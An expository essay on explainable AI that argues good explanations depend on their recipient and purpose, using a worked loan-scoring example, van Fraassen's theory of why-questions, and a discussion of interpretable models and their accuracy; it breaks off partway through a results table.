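# How Explanations of AI Systems Depend on Their Recipient and Purpose

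## What is being explained, and the main ways of doing it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems intelligible to people. The field is older than today's systems. MYCIN, a program of the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Most current work concerns machine learning, where a training procedure derives the rule from data, often in a form that nobody can simply read. DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a four-year programme on explainable AI in 2017. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a set of slides for that programme, lists questions a user might have about a system, including why it did one thing, why it did not do something else, when to trust it and how to correct an error. Answering these questions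 requires quite different information, so a good explanation of why a system did something may be useless to someone who needs to correct an error.

### Models, features and outputs

In this field, a model is a function that turns a description of a case into a result. The description consists of input features, which are numbers or categories, such as an applicant's income, the words of an email or the brightness of a pixel. The result, called the output, may be a score, a probability, a price or a label. Training sets the model's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, so that its outputs fit past cases.

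Take an invented bank whose model has three features and four internal numbers:

score = 50 + 10 × monthly income (in thousands of euros) − 15 × missed payments in the last year + 2 × years at the current address

The bank lends to anyone who scores 70 or more. One applicant earns €2,000 a month, missed two payments in the last year and has lived at her address for five years. Her score is 50 + 20 − 30 + 10 = 50, and the bank refuses her. The average applicant, with €3,000 a month, one missed payment and ten years at the same address, scores 85. The refused applicant is usually called the decision subject, meaning a person affected by a decision that an AI system made or informed.

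Anyone with the formula can check this refusal by hand, but nobody can check a large model's decision that way. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) points out that the internal state of a modern model can consist of millions of interdependent variables, and that it is extremely hard to convey such a state to a layperson in a way that helps them reason about the model. Large language models have since raised the number to billions, and a complete printout of their weights would be useless to almost any reader.

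This is the usual reason for calling a large model opaque, or a black box, but there is another. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt uses the term both when an observer does not know or cannot access a model's internals and when the observer has them but finds them too complex to understand. Opacity therefore depends on the observer as well as the model. The bank's four-number formula is a black box to the applicant if the bank keeps it secret, perhaps to protect a trade secret or to stop applicants from gaming the score. A large neural network can be a black box to the engineers who trained it. Disclosure would remove the first kind of opacity but do little about the second.

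### The claim that every explanation has a context

Gunning, Stefik and colleagues (2019) write in *XAI*, a short overview in *Science Robotics*, that the context of every explanation depends on the task, abilities and expectations of the system's user. They conclude that the definitions of interpretability and explainability depend on the domain.

In the loan example, the applicant's task may be to decide whether to apply again in the spring, so she needs to know what would change the result. An analyst at the bank may want to check whether two points per year of residence is a sensible weight. Ability matters because the analyst can easily understand a weighted sum and the applicant may not. Expectations also matter, because if the applicant was counting on approval, she will probably want to know what set her apart from people who got it, and a list of everything in the formula does not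 single that out.

Gunning and colleagues state the claim as a principle and report no experiment to support it. They also concede that the field has no common way to measure whether explanations make a system more intelligible to users. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) had already offered a narrower, plausible conjecture that interpretability depends on the audience. It suggests that machine learning practitioners may be able to read a small Bayesian network (a diagram of which quantities depend on which, with probabilities attached), whereas lay people may be more comfortable with a few weighted features.

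The word "user" in the claim is too narrow. A refused applicant does not use the bank's system, and neither does a court that reviews the refusal, yet both may be owed an explanation. "Recipient" means the person or body that gets the explanation, so it covers them as well as users.

### One output or the whole model

A request for an explanation may concern a single output or the model's behaviour in general. Researchers call the first kind of question local ("Why did this applicant score 50?") and the second global ("How does the score depend on missed payments?"). In the loan model, you can answer both questions with the same line of arithmetic, which is one reason such models are convenient.

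For a complex model, an explanation of a single case can differ from an explanation of the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues note that an explanation that holds near one case need not hold elsewhere, and that a feature with great influence overall may hardly matter to that case. A complete global explanation is also rarely available. According to Mittelstadt, an observer can currently follow the entire logic of a model only if it is fairly simple, with few features and few interactions between them. For larger models, the realistic aim is to understand some part or characteristic of the model.

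Some questions are about the people and institutions around a system. The applicant might ask who tested the system, whose records the bank used to train it, or who is responsible for its mistakes. Even a thorough analysis of the formula would not answer that last question. Mittelstadt uses "transparency" for these matters and "interpretability" for the system itself. He adds that the field has not settled on a definition of either word, so other writers draw the line elsewhere.

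### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

There are two ways to explain the model itself. In the first, the developer trains a model that people can read, such as a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability), instead of a random forest, which pools the outputs of many decision trees. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, calls this interpretability by design. In the second, post-hoc explanation, a separate method produces the explanation after training. Many post-hoc methods change the inputs and record how the outputs change, without using the model's internals, so they apply to any model.

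In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) say that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, because it represents itself perfectly and is easy to understand. This supports reading a model directly when the recipient can follow the whole path from input to output. For deep networks and other complex models, Lundberg and Lee say we must instead use a simpler "explanation model", an interpretable approximation of the original.

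An approximation used in place of the model may be easy to read but unfaithful, meaning that it does not correctly describe what the model did. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that, in most cases, only a full description of the model can be completely faithful. They ask instead for accuracy near the case being explained. Mittelstadt treats the approximation as a tool for deriving explanatory statements about the original model, not as an explanation in its own right. Those statements may hold only where the approximation is good.

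### Five kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for how far it moved the output from a reference value, often the average output. In *Shapley Values*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, a model prices a flat at €300,000 when the average is €310,000. The attribution splits the −€10,000 difference into +€30,000 for a nearby park, +€10,000 for the floor area, €0 for being on the second floor and −€50,000 for a ban on cats.

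A counterfactual explanation identifies which changes to the input would have changed the output. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and explains that an income of £45,000 would have secured it, without disclosing anything about the model's inner workings.

Another approach is to fit a simple local model around one case. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, makes many altered copies of the case, records the complex model's output for each, and fits a short weighted sum to the results, counting the copies nearest the original most heavily. If the complex model has diagnosed flu, a doctor might see sneezing and headache listed in favour of the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue against it.

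A saliency map highlights the areas of an image that most influenced a classifier's output. It doesn't show what about those areas mattered, so the viewer has to work that out.

Explanation by example presents other cases instead of features or weights. Mittelstadt describes a version that uses the trained model to measure similarity and find the training cases closest to the one being explained. The bank would show the applicant the records of the earlier borrowers most similar to her by that measure.

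The categories overlap. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including LIME, share one mathematical form. Each approximates the model's output as a starting value plus one number per feature. By that definition, the weighted sum that LIME fits around a case is also a feature attribution.

### Attribution in the loan model

If a model is a weighted sum of its features, the attribution to each feature is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value.

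| Feature | Weight | Applicant | Average | Difference | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −15 | 2 | 1 | +1 | −15 |
| Monthly income (thousand euros) | +10 | 2 | 3 | −1 | −10 |
| Years at address | +2 | 5 | 10 | −5 | −10 |
| Total | | | | | −35 |

The three products in the last column add up to −35, which is exactly the difference between the refused applicant's score of 50 and the average score of 85. The two must match, because subtracting the average applicant's score from hers cancels the constant 50 and leaves only those products. The derivation in *Shapley Values* works the same way for any number of features. Lundberg and Lee give the same rule for linear models, assuming that the features are independent, but print the model's constant as the starting value. Here that would give 50 − 35 = 15 instead of her score of 50. The starting value must be the average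 prediction, 85, and they use an average prediction as the base value elsewhere in the paper.

These numbers are easy to misread. The −15 for missed payments compares the applicant with someone who missed one payment. With no missed payments, she would have gained 30 points, not 15, and scored 80, enough for the loan. A feature can also have a small attribution and still be important to the model. An applicant with exactly one missed payment gets an attribution of zero for missed payments, even though that feature has the largest weight per unit.

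A feature's contribution is harder to determine when features interact, for instance if a missed payment deducted more points at a low income than at a high one. The contribution of income then depends on whether one has already accounted for missed payments. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, deal with this by averaging a feature's contribution over every possible order of adding the features. The number of combinations doubles with each new feature, so in practice programs use a sample of them.

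Even in the linear case, somebody has to choose the reference group, and the choice can change the reasons. American lenders face this choice when they write to people they have turned down. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, official commentary on a US credit rule, accepts several ways of selecting the reasons for a refusal based on a credit score. One is to find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. For the refused applicant, this method gives the ranking in the table above, with missed payments first and the other two factors tied for second.

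Another accepted method compares the applicant with the average of those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose that at the invented bank these people average €3,000 a month, one missed payment and three years at the address, for a score of 71. Compared with them, the applicant still gets −15 for missed payments and −10 for income, but her five years at one address now count as +4, for a total of −21. Length of residence is therefore no longer listed as a reason. The formula and her application are unchanged, and both sets of figures are faithful to the model. The first set explains why she scored below the typical applicant, and the second explains why she scored below people who only just got the loan.

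## The argument that a good explanation depends on who asks and for what purpose

In the loan example, a change of reference group changed the reasons for a refusal, although the formula and the application stayed the same. A general argument from the philosophy of explanation leads us to expect this. It has four premises:

1. An explanation answers a question, usually of the form "why this rather than that?"
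2. The asker's situation fixes the contrast (the "that" in the question) and the kind of answer wanted.
3. A complete account of a complex system is more than anyone can use, so a usable explanation leaves something out.
4. What the explainer may leave out depends on the recipient's knowledge and purpose.

An explanation that suits one recipient may therefore omit what another needs, and no single explanation is best for everyone.

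### Van Fraassen's theory of why-questions

Earlier philosophers of science had looked for the right relation between a theory and the fact it explains. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, added context to that relation. He argued that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the wording of a question does not settle what someone is asking.

His example is "Why is this conductor warped?" The topic is the fact that the asker wants explained, here that the conductor is warped. The contrast class is the set of alternatives the asker is considering, including the topic. The asker may wonder why this conductor warped rather than another, or why it warped instead of keeping its shape. The relevance relation is the kind of reason the asker wants. The asker may want to know the events that led up to the warping, the standing conditions that let those events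 cause it (a magnetic field, say), or the function that a warped conductor serves in a power station.

Van Fraassen represents a question as a triple, Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩, where P is the topic, X the contrast class and R the relevance relation. A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It implies that P is true, that every other member of X is false, and that A is true and stands in the relation R to P and X. The word "because" means only that A stands in this relation. If someone asks van Fraassen why he got up at seven, "because the milkman's clatter woke me" is an answer if they want the events leading up to it. If they want a motive, it doesn't answer the question, and he would have to say that he got up from habit.

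Some why-questions have no answer because they assume something false. If the refused applicant asks why the bank rejected her rather than her colleague, when it rejected both, the helpful response is to correct her. An explainer can start from the recipient's question without accepting its assumptions.

A relevant answer can still be poor. Van Fraassen judges an answer by how likely it is to be true, how strongly it favours the fact being explained over the alternatives, and how it compares with rival answers. He describes a university where each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, but women had a lower overall admission rate because they tended to apply to departments that admitted few people. "Because she is a woman" looks like a reason for Janet's rejection, but once we learn that she applied to the history department, her sex no longer makes rejection more likely.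 Van Fraassen had less confidence in these criteria than in the rest of his theory, and he gave no formula for combining them.

### One refusal, three contrasts

The refused applicant, with €2,000 a month, two missed payments and five years at her address, scored 50. Suppose she is thinking of a friend who got the loan with an income of €4,000, one missed payment and seven years at the same address, for a score of 89. As before, each attribution is the weight times the difference between the two people:

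- income: 10 × (2 − 4) = −20
- missed payments: −15 × (2 − 1) = −15
- years at address: 2 × (5 − 7) = −4

The total is −39, the gap between 50 and 89. Changing the comparison from the average applicant to the friend replaces missed payments with income as the top factor.

She might instead be asking why the bank refuses her now when it lent to her two years ago. Suppose that back then she had the same income, no missed payments and three years at her address, which gave her 76 points.

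| Compared with | Their score | Income | Missed payments | Years at address | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average applicant | 85 | −10 | −15 | −10 | −35 |
| The approved friend | 89 | −20 | −15 | −4 | −39 |
| Herself two years ago | 76 | 0 | −30 | +4 | −26 |

Income drops out of the last row, although it is still just as low, and her years at the address now count in her favour. All three rows are faithful to the model, but a reader who sees only one, without being told which comparison it uses, could easily mistake it for a fixed ranking of what matters to the bank.

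Some techniques need a comparison before they can produce any numbers. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, point out that Integrated Gradients, an attribution method for neural networks, can explain an input only relative to a reference point that somebody has to supply.

*From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) shows that a decision subject can also narrow her question step by step. "Why did I get this result?" covers the whole history that led to the output. "Why did I not get the other result?" covers only what separates the two results. "Which applications close to mine would have succeeded?" is narrower still, since it leaves out what the model does with people very unlike her.

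People asking about the same contrast can want different kinds of reasons. The table is useful to someone who wants scoring factors. If the applicant wants to know why she missed two payments, the answer may be that her employer cut her hours, which is not in the formula. An auditor who asks what the pass mark is for needs to know about the bank's expected losses.

An argument about explanations can fail if it confuses two different questions. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, discusses London's claim that medicine often manages without explanations, since clinicians prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Buijsman replies that they could still explain why they chose it, for example because it had helped patients with similar symptoms. Why a drug works and why a doctor prescribes it are separate questions, and a doctor can answer the second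 well without knowing the answer to the first.

A user may settle on a question that no technique can answer. In *What do algorithms explain?*, Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, whose spam filter has caught a particular email, and list seven questions she might reasonably ask. Even "Why is this email classified as spam?" has more than one reading. Alice may want a general rule that would have let her predict the classification, such as a rule about the sender's domain. Or, now that she knows the classification, she may want a small edit to the email that would reverse it. She might also ask what distinguishes spam from normal email, which need not concern the filter. Renftle and colleagues conclude that current algorithms can answer only questions that reduce to how to represent the model as a simple function of attributes that people can interpret.

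### Leaving things out

Räz argues that citing the entire model, with its training data and training procedure, would not explain an output, because nobody could grasp it all. Another difficulty is that the same decision always has arbitrarily many counterfactual explanations, as Mattioli and colleagues observe. Even in the three-feature loan model, the applicant would have passed with an income of €4,000, with no missed payments or with fifteen years at her address. Many combinations of smaller changes would also have been enough, so somebody has to choose which changes to tell her about.

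The choice of explanation depends partly on what the person asking already knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the example of using the equations of general relativity to explain why the sun bends starlight, which may enlighten a physicist but mean nothing to a layperson. Purpose matters separately. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) compare two ways of understanding a light switch. A person who only wants light needs to know that flipping the switch turns on the bulb. Knowing that the switch closes a circuit and that the current heats a filament is more useful to someone who will have to deal with other circuits. Sokol and Flach's definition of explainability includes the recipient, who uses background knowledge in a particular context to reason about what a system reveals until they understand it.

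Van Fraassen's triple does not capture all of this because, as Räz notes, an expert and a layperson may ask exactly the same question, with the same contrast, and still need different answers. A sketch of the expert's explanation may mislead the layperson if nobody tells her how it departs from the full one, but telling her everything would overload her again. Räz suggests offering the sketch together with an expert who can explain the differences that matter for her goals. He concedes that this requires far more resources than one sketch for everybody.

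### Does context select explanations or create them?

The claim that explanation depends on context can mean two things. The weak thesis is that many accounts of a system are true, and context determines which to give. The strong thesis is that context helps determine whether something is an explanation at all, so the same facts could explain an event for one person but not for another.

The difference matters because opponents of pragmatic theories can accept the weak thesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traditional theories are compatible with people wanting different facts explained, or wanting them explained against different contrasts. These theories would be threatened only if people's interests still decided whether an account explained a fact once that fact had been fully specified. On the encyclopedia's reading, van Fraassen makes this stronger claim. In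 *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, an earlier chapter of the same book, he calls the term "explains" "radically context-dependent" and treats explanatory power as a reason to use a theory, not to believe it.

He supports the claim with a story about a tower. Its owner explains the length of its shadow by its height. A maid later explains the height by the shadow. She says the owner had killed the woman he loved and vowed that the shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love. Which fact explains the other therefore seems to depend on the context. Critics answer that the owner's wish for such a shadow, which he had before he built the tower, explains the height, and the shadow itself does not. This answer is convincing, and it means the story contains two different questions with ordinary answers rather than one explanation that can run in either direction.

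Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised the broader objection in 1987 that van Fraassen's formal theory places no limit on the relevance relation, so for any two true statements we can define a relation by which one explains the other. They imagined a relation of "astral influence" between the time of a person's death and the positions of the planets at that moment. The theory would then allow the planets to explain the death.

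A defender can reply that the context includes accepted science, which recognises no astral influence. This excludes the planets, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that a scientific explanation then becomes whatever uses claims and relevance relations that current science approves, which is no help when scientists disagree about whether a theory explains something. Kitcher and Salmon argue that van Fraassen must either let anything explain anything or accept constraints, which would commit him to the view, which he denies, that theories can have an objective merit beyond fitting the observations. In *The Pragmatics of explanation*, Cani (2016) maintains that the objection misunderstands the role of context.

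This problem is easier for AI models than for science in general, because one can often test relevance directly. The bank's formula has no term for star signs, so changing an applicant's star sign does not change her score. Her star sign therefore can't be a reason for the refusal, even if the person asking is interested in astrology. Räz makes a similar point about an applicant who asks which nearby applications would have succeeded. An adequate answer has to draw on the model's decision boundary, the line between inputs that get one result and inputs that get the other, and her choice of question does not move that line.

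David Lewis's account of explanation does not need the strong thesis. In his 1986 essay *Causal Explanation*, he held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. That history is objective, and context only affects which part of it we mention. The four premises fit this view, since they require only that recipients need different selections from the facts. The three rows of the loan table illustrate this, since they all come from one formula.

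Lewis's picture fits some techniques better than others. Buijsman points out that a counterfactual explanation can be exactly true while leaving out most of the model, whereas it is hard to assess how well a linear approximation agrees with the original model. An approximation can be false as well as incomplete, and the fact that recipients need different selections of information does not justify giving any of them a distortion. Räz accepts that understanding a complex model usually requires some deliberate simplification of this sort, but asks explainers to label it. He warns that later users often drop the label.

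### Small models and questions without a contrast

The premise that explanations leave things out seems to fail for models small enough to show in full. The bank could print its formula, and readers could use it to work out the answer to every comparison in the table. Räz argues that such a global explanation makes separate counterfactual explanations unnecessary, provided people can understand it.

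This exception is real but limited. Mattioli and colleagues think that a complete explanation of even an accurate interpretable model would usually be beyond human understanding. The applicant can understand the loan formula easily enough, but she cannot learn from it whom to compare herself with or why the bank chose those weights.

Räz also rejects the claim that every explanation is contrastive. An applicant may just ask which data the bank used. If the file shows two missed payments and she missed none, she has learned something that partly explains the refusal, without comparing it with any other outcome.

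A contrastive question can also leave out relevant complaints. A loan applicant who asks "What would I have to change to be approved?" takes the bank's formula for granted and considers only what she could change. She may have a better complaint about the formula, or about the bank's decision to automate lending at all. "Why did I get this result?" is unfocused, but leaves room for those complaints. The second premise of the argument from context therefore needs some caution, because the question a person asks first may be narrower than the one she has reason to ask.

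### Pragmatism and pluralism about AI

Philosophers of AI have mostly adopted the milder form of the pragmatic view. Andrés Páez, who announced a "pragmatic turn" in the field in a 2019 paper, argued that researchers should aim at understanding, which simplified models can provide, and worry less about explanation in the strict philosophical sense. In 2022, Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson proposed explanatory pragmatism, a framework that makes explainability relative to audience and purpose but keeps a single underlying definition. In Oliver Buchholz's 2023 means-end account, explanation techniques are instruments whose suitability depends on what one wants to explain, to whom and for what goal.

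Pluralists go further and deny that there is a single kind of explanation to adapt. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, distinguishes four kinds. Diagnostic explanations expose a model's inner mechanisms, explications make an output understandable, expectation explanations give stable generalisations about the model's behaviour, and role explanations justify its use in a social setting. Yao ties the differences to what people might want to change. Someone who asks why a model classifies an image as it does may be interested in the features of that image, which suggests changing the input, or in how labels are distributed across the training data, which suggests changing the dataset. In Yao's view, no kind of explanation replaces the others, just as describing how electrons move through a processor does not replace explaining what the program does.

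This variety does not make every answer acceptable. Räz hopes that the field will arrive at a limited set of reasonable requests, each with a limited set of acceptable answers, but admits that nobody has identified these sets yet. He also warns against relying too heavily on the philosophy of science. Philosophers have not agreed on what makes an explanation good, so a technique's output is not shown to be a good explanation just because it fits one of their theories. For the same reason, van Fraassen's triple is useful here for sorting questions but not for establishing that an answer is good.

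Mattioli and colleagues compared four ways of producing saliency maps for neural networks, all built on the same mathematical operation, and concluded that small technical changes brought in different assumptions about what an explanation is. Using plain gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each input, assumes that the explanation exists in the model for anyone to compute. Layer-wise relevance propagation stipulates that an explanation is a set of numbers that add up approximately to the output, and its inventors supported it mainly with experiments on how good the resulting images looked. Mattioli and colleagues based their classification on the original papers and acknowledge that later work may have given a method other support. They advise medical researchers to use methods that treat explanations as independent of the human mind.

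### Where fitting the audience becomes persuasion

If a good explanation is one that suits its audience, an explainer might tell people whatever satisfies them. This is a serious concern because people's satisfaction with an explanation is a poor indicator of whether it is true. For example, images that look convincing may not show what the model used. Mattioli and colleagues also point to the risk of "fairwashing", in which a selective explanation makes an unfair system look fair.

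The usual defence is to judge truth and suitability separately, so that a false explanation fails even if it satisfies its audience. The philosopher Peter Achinstein, whose theory is pragmatic, calls an explanation correct if what it states is true, but allows that a correct explanation can still be a bad one for a particular audience. Yao likewise treats accuracy and understanding as criteria that can be assessed independently. Räz holds that an explanation needs enough of both, although each simplification that helps people grasp a model makes the explanation less accurate.

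This deals with lies, but selective truths are harder to deal with. Suppose the bank wants the refusal to look like the applicant's own fault. It could compare her with herself two years ago and report that missed payments account for the whole fall in her score. The statement is true, but it hides the −20 for income that separates her from her friend, so she may believe that her income was never a problem. Checking the figures against the formula would reveal no error.

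Van Fraassen's theory at least shows what is wrong with the bank's statement. The recipient asked about her friend, but the bank answered a question about her past. A provider whose interests conflict with the recipient's has an obvious motive to substitute one question for another, and the recipient can notice this only if the provider tells her whom it compared her with.

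## Fully interpretable models

If the refused applicant had the loan formula, she could check the bank's choice of comparison herself. Gunning and colleagues call a model fully interpretable if it gives "full and completely transparent explanations", but they don't explain how to tell when transparency is complete. Mittelstadt requires that a human be able to understand all the causes of a given output. He also mentions an easier definition to test, under which a model is interpretable if a well-informed person could consistently predict what it will do.

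### Lipton's three tests

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes three things people may mean when they call a model transparent. Simulatability means that a person can work through the whole model in reasonable time, using the input and the parameters to do every calculation that leads to the output. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency means that we understand the training procedure that set the parameters, ideally well enough to prove that it will arrive at a single solution even on new data.

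The loan model passes the first two tests. Anyone can do the three multiplications and add up the results, and each weight has a plain meaning, such as 15 points lost per missed payment. Whether it passes the third depends on where the bank got its weights. If the bank fitted them to past loans by least squares (choosing the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors), there is only one solution, provided that no feature duplicates the information in the others. If a manager picked the weights by judgement, there is no training procedure to understand, but the applicant can still follow every step of her score's calculation.

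A model is therefore fully interpretable for a recipient who can step through all of it and knows what the parts mean. The training test matters more to someone who has to retrain the model or who asks why a missed payment deducts 15 points rather than 5. Writers use the name of this test, algorithmic transparency, in different ways. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) defines it as understanding the procedure the model uses to produce its output. A nearest-neighbour model, which finds the most similar past case and copies its result, meets that definition.

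### Three models that look interpretable

If the bank extends its formula to 300 features, the formula is still a weighted sum fitted by least squares. But at ten seconds per feature, an applicant would need 50 minutes to work out her score by hand, and she could not keep the whole calculation in mind. The individual weights also become harder to interpret. Lipton points out that the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. With 300 overlapping features, each weight describes the effect of one feature given the other 299, but readers rarely interpret it that way.

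A decision tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions in a row can have 2²⁰ endpoints, just over a million, but each applicant answers only 20 questions. Lipton therefore suggests two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the computation needed for a single output. An applicant can follow her own path through the tree, but an auditor checking whether any path treats older applicants worse has to consider all of them.

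The third model is a short list of rules: refuse if V17 is above 0.3, otherwise refuse if V4 is below −1.2, otherwise lend. The rules are easy to apply, but if V17 and V4 are quantities that another program has computed from card transactions, the applicant learns nothing from them about why the bank refused her. For this reason, Lipton says that models with anonymous or highly engineered features are not decomposable.

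He concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a large one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. A model's type is therefore a poor guide to its interpretability unless we also know its size and features.

### Interpretable to whom

Both tests depend on the recipient. "Reasonable time" is longer for an auditor with a spreadsheet and a month to work than for an applicant on the phone. V17 may be clear to the engineer who designed it. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, give the example of a lender that attributes a refusal to the applicant's low "income" and low "character". Most people understand "income" but can only guess what "character" means.

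Rossberg and colleagues developed two questionnaires, one for numerical features and one for categorical features, and tested them on 1,440 people. Respondents report whether they understand what a feature means and how it is measured, and whether they see why it would help predict the outcome. A developer could use the average scores for a group of recipients to choose features before training a model. However, the scores measure how well people think they understand a feature, and someone may be confident about "income" without knowing whether the bank means income before or after tax.

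*Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) accepts that how simple a model must be depends on its user. But it argues, following Lipton, that human cognition is so limited that disagreement about what is simple enough spans only a few orders of magnitude. People may reasonably disagree about a formula with 30 features, but nobody can step through a model with a billion parameters, whatever their training.

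### How developers build them

The simplest method is to keep a weighted sum short. The lasso is linear regression with a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero and so removes those features. A sparse scoring system allows only a few features, each with a small whole number of points, so that a doctor or a loan officer can memorise it. A rule list consists of if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that fits a case determines the prediction.

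Decision trees are usually built greedily. The program picks the question that best separates the cases at hand, then repeats this within each branch, and never reconsiders an earlier question. This is fast but can produce a larger tree than necessary. Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees (GOSDT) is a method that searches for the best tree as a whole. It minimises

objective = share of cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

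where a leaf is an endpoint of the tree and λ is a number the developer chooses. Take 1,000 past loans and λ = 0.01. A tree with four leaves and 80 errors scores 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.12. A tree with seven leaves and 60 errors scores 0.06 + 0.07 = 0.13, so the smaller tree wins although it makes more errors. In effect, each additional leaf has to remove more than ten errors to be worth having.

There are too many possible trees to check one by one. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, describe GOSDT as a search that uses bounds to find provably optimal trees over yes-or-no features. A bound is a limit on how good a group of trees could be. Once the search has found the tree that scores 0.12, for example, it can ignore every tree with 12 or more leaves, because the penalty alone would be at least 0.12. It also doesn't need to split any leaf with fewer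 than ten errors, since the split would raise the penalty by more than it could reduce the error. The search stops when no remaining tree could beat the best one found. The result is optimal for those 1,000 loans, that λ and the yes-or-no questions the developer supplied (such as "income below €2,500?"), but the proof does not extend to future applicants.

Additive models keep the structure of the loan formula but replace each weight with a curve. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, writes the general form as

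g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

Here β₀ is a constant, each f is a curve for one feature, and g converts the prediction to a suitable scale, such as log-odds for a probability. In the loan formula every curve is a straight line, so the fifth missed payment lowers the score as much as the first. An additive model could learn that the first lowers it by 5 points and the second by 25. The reader looks up one value on each curve and adds them. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used model of this type, builds its curves from many small decision trees.

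A separate curve for each feature cannot show that a missed payment matters more at a low income, so many additive models include terms for pairs of features, drawn as contour maps. Koike objects that the curves and maps are often too jagged for practitioners to compare with what they know about the subject. His model, BAM, allows only smooth maps with a single peak or valley. In his example, which predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic, one passenger's score is the sum of a constant, −0.010, and the values from three maps, 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. The total of about −1.92 corresponds to a 13% chance of survival, and nearly all of it comes from the −2.012 for age and ticket class.

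### The argument for using them when the stakes are high

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that developers should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Her main argument is that an explanation that always agreed with an opaque model could replace it, while one that only approximates the model is wrong about some cases. The recipient usually can't tell whether their own case is one of them. An approximation that reproduces 95% of a bank's decisions gives a wrong account of the decision for at least one applicant in 20. A fully interpretable model avoids this problem because the recipient reads the calculation that produced the decision.

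*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and co-authors, turns this into a principle that high-stakes decisions should use an interpretable model, if possible, rather than an "explained" black box. It adds the practical reason that complicated models combined with messy data lead to worse decisions. Suppose the bank's file wrongly lists two missed payments for the refused applicant. With the formula, she and the loan officer can see that the error lowered her score by 30 points and led to the refusal. The officer could also correct the record and rerun an opaque model, but the formula makes it much clearer which entries are worth checking.

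This argument is strong against approximations, but it doesn't cover every post-hoc explanation, because a counterfactual can be exactly true of an opaque model. Interpretability also doesn't help an applicant if the bank keeps the formula secret. The principle applies only "if possible", so whether it applies depends largely on whether an interpretable model can be accurate enough.

### Whether they cost accuracy

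Gunning and colleagues suggested that performance and explainability may inherently conflict, with deep learning typically the most accurate and least explainable and decision trees the reverse. They illustrated this with a "notional graph" that has no units or data. Rudin and her co-authors reject the trade-off. They say that most algorithms predict about equally well on tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns, such as a bank's loan records.

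Earlier evidence partly supported them. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) reports that David Hand had shown more than 15 years earlier that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. Billa and colleagues report that *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation centred on additive models, also found strong evidence against the trade-off.

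A larger benchmark gives a less favourable picture. *TabArena* (2025) rates models by Elo, the system used in chess, where a higher rating means that a model beats the others more often. The benchmark contains 51 tabular datasets, of which, according to *Position* (2026), 38 are classification tasks and 13 are regression tasks (predicting a number). *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) explains that a rating of 1000 corresponds to a random forest with default settings. In the 2025 results, tuned and pooled versions of the models received these ratings:

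| Model | Type | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | neural network | 1569 |
| LightGBM | many decision trees added together | 1532 |
| EBM | additive | 1292 |
| Linear | weighted sum | 919 |

By the usual Elo formula, the 240-point gap means that EBM would beat LightGBM on about one dataset in five. The linear model would beat LightGBM on about one in 35. Elo ratings depend on how often a model wins, not by how much, so a model can get a low rating by losing often, even if the margins are too small to matter to a bank. This may partly explain why these results look worse for additive models than Kruschel and colleagues' results do.

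The best opaque models have also improved since. In *TabAbax* (2026), the model Kumo-Tabular ranks first on the 13 regression datasets with an Elo of 2395. That is far above the rating of a default random forest, although ratings from different sets of data are not directly comparable.

The cost of interpretability varies a great deal with the data. Koike compared models on six tabular datasets. On 70,692 health records used to predict diabetes, he measured the chance that a model ranks a random person with the condition above a random person without it. Logistic regression achieved 0.825, EBM 0.829 and EBM with pairs of features 0.831, so a bank of clinics would lose almost nothing by choosing the simplest. On records of bicycle rentals, where features interact strongly, the differences were large:

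| Model | What a reader has to inspect | Error (root mean square, in rentals) |
|---|---|---|
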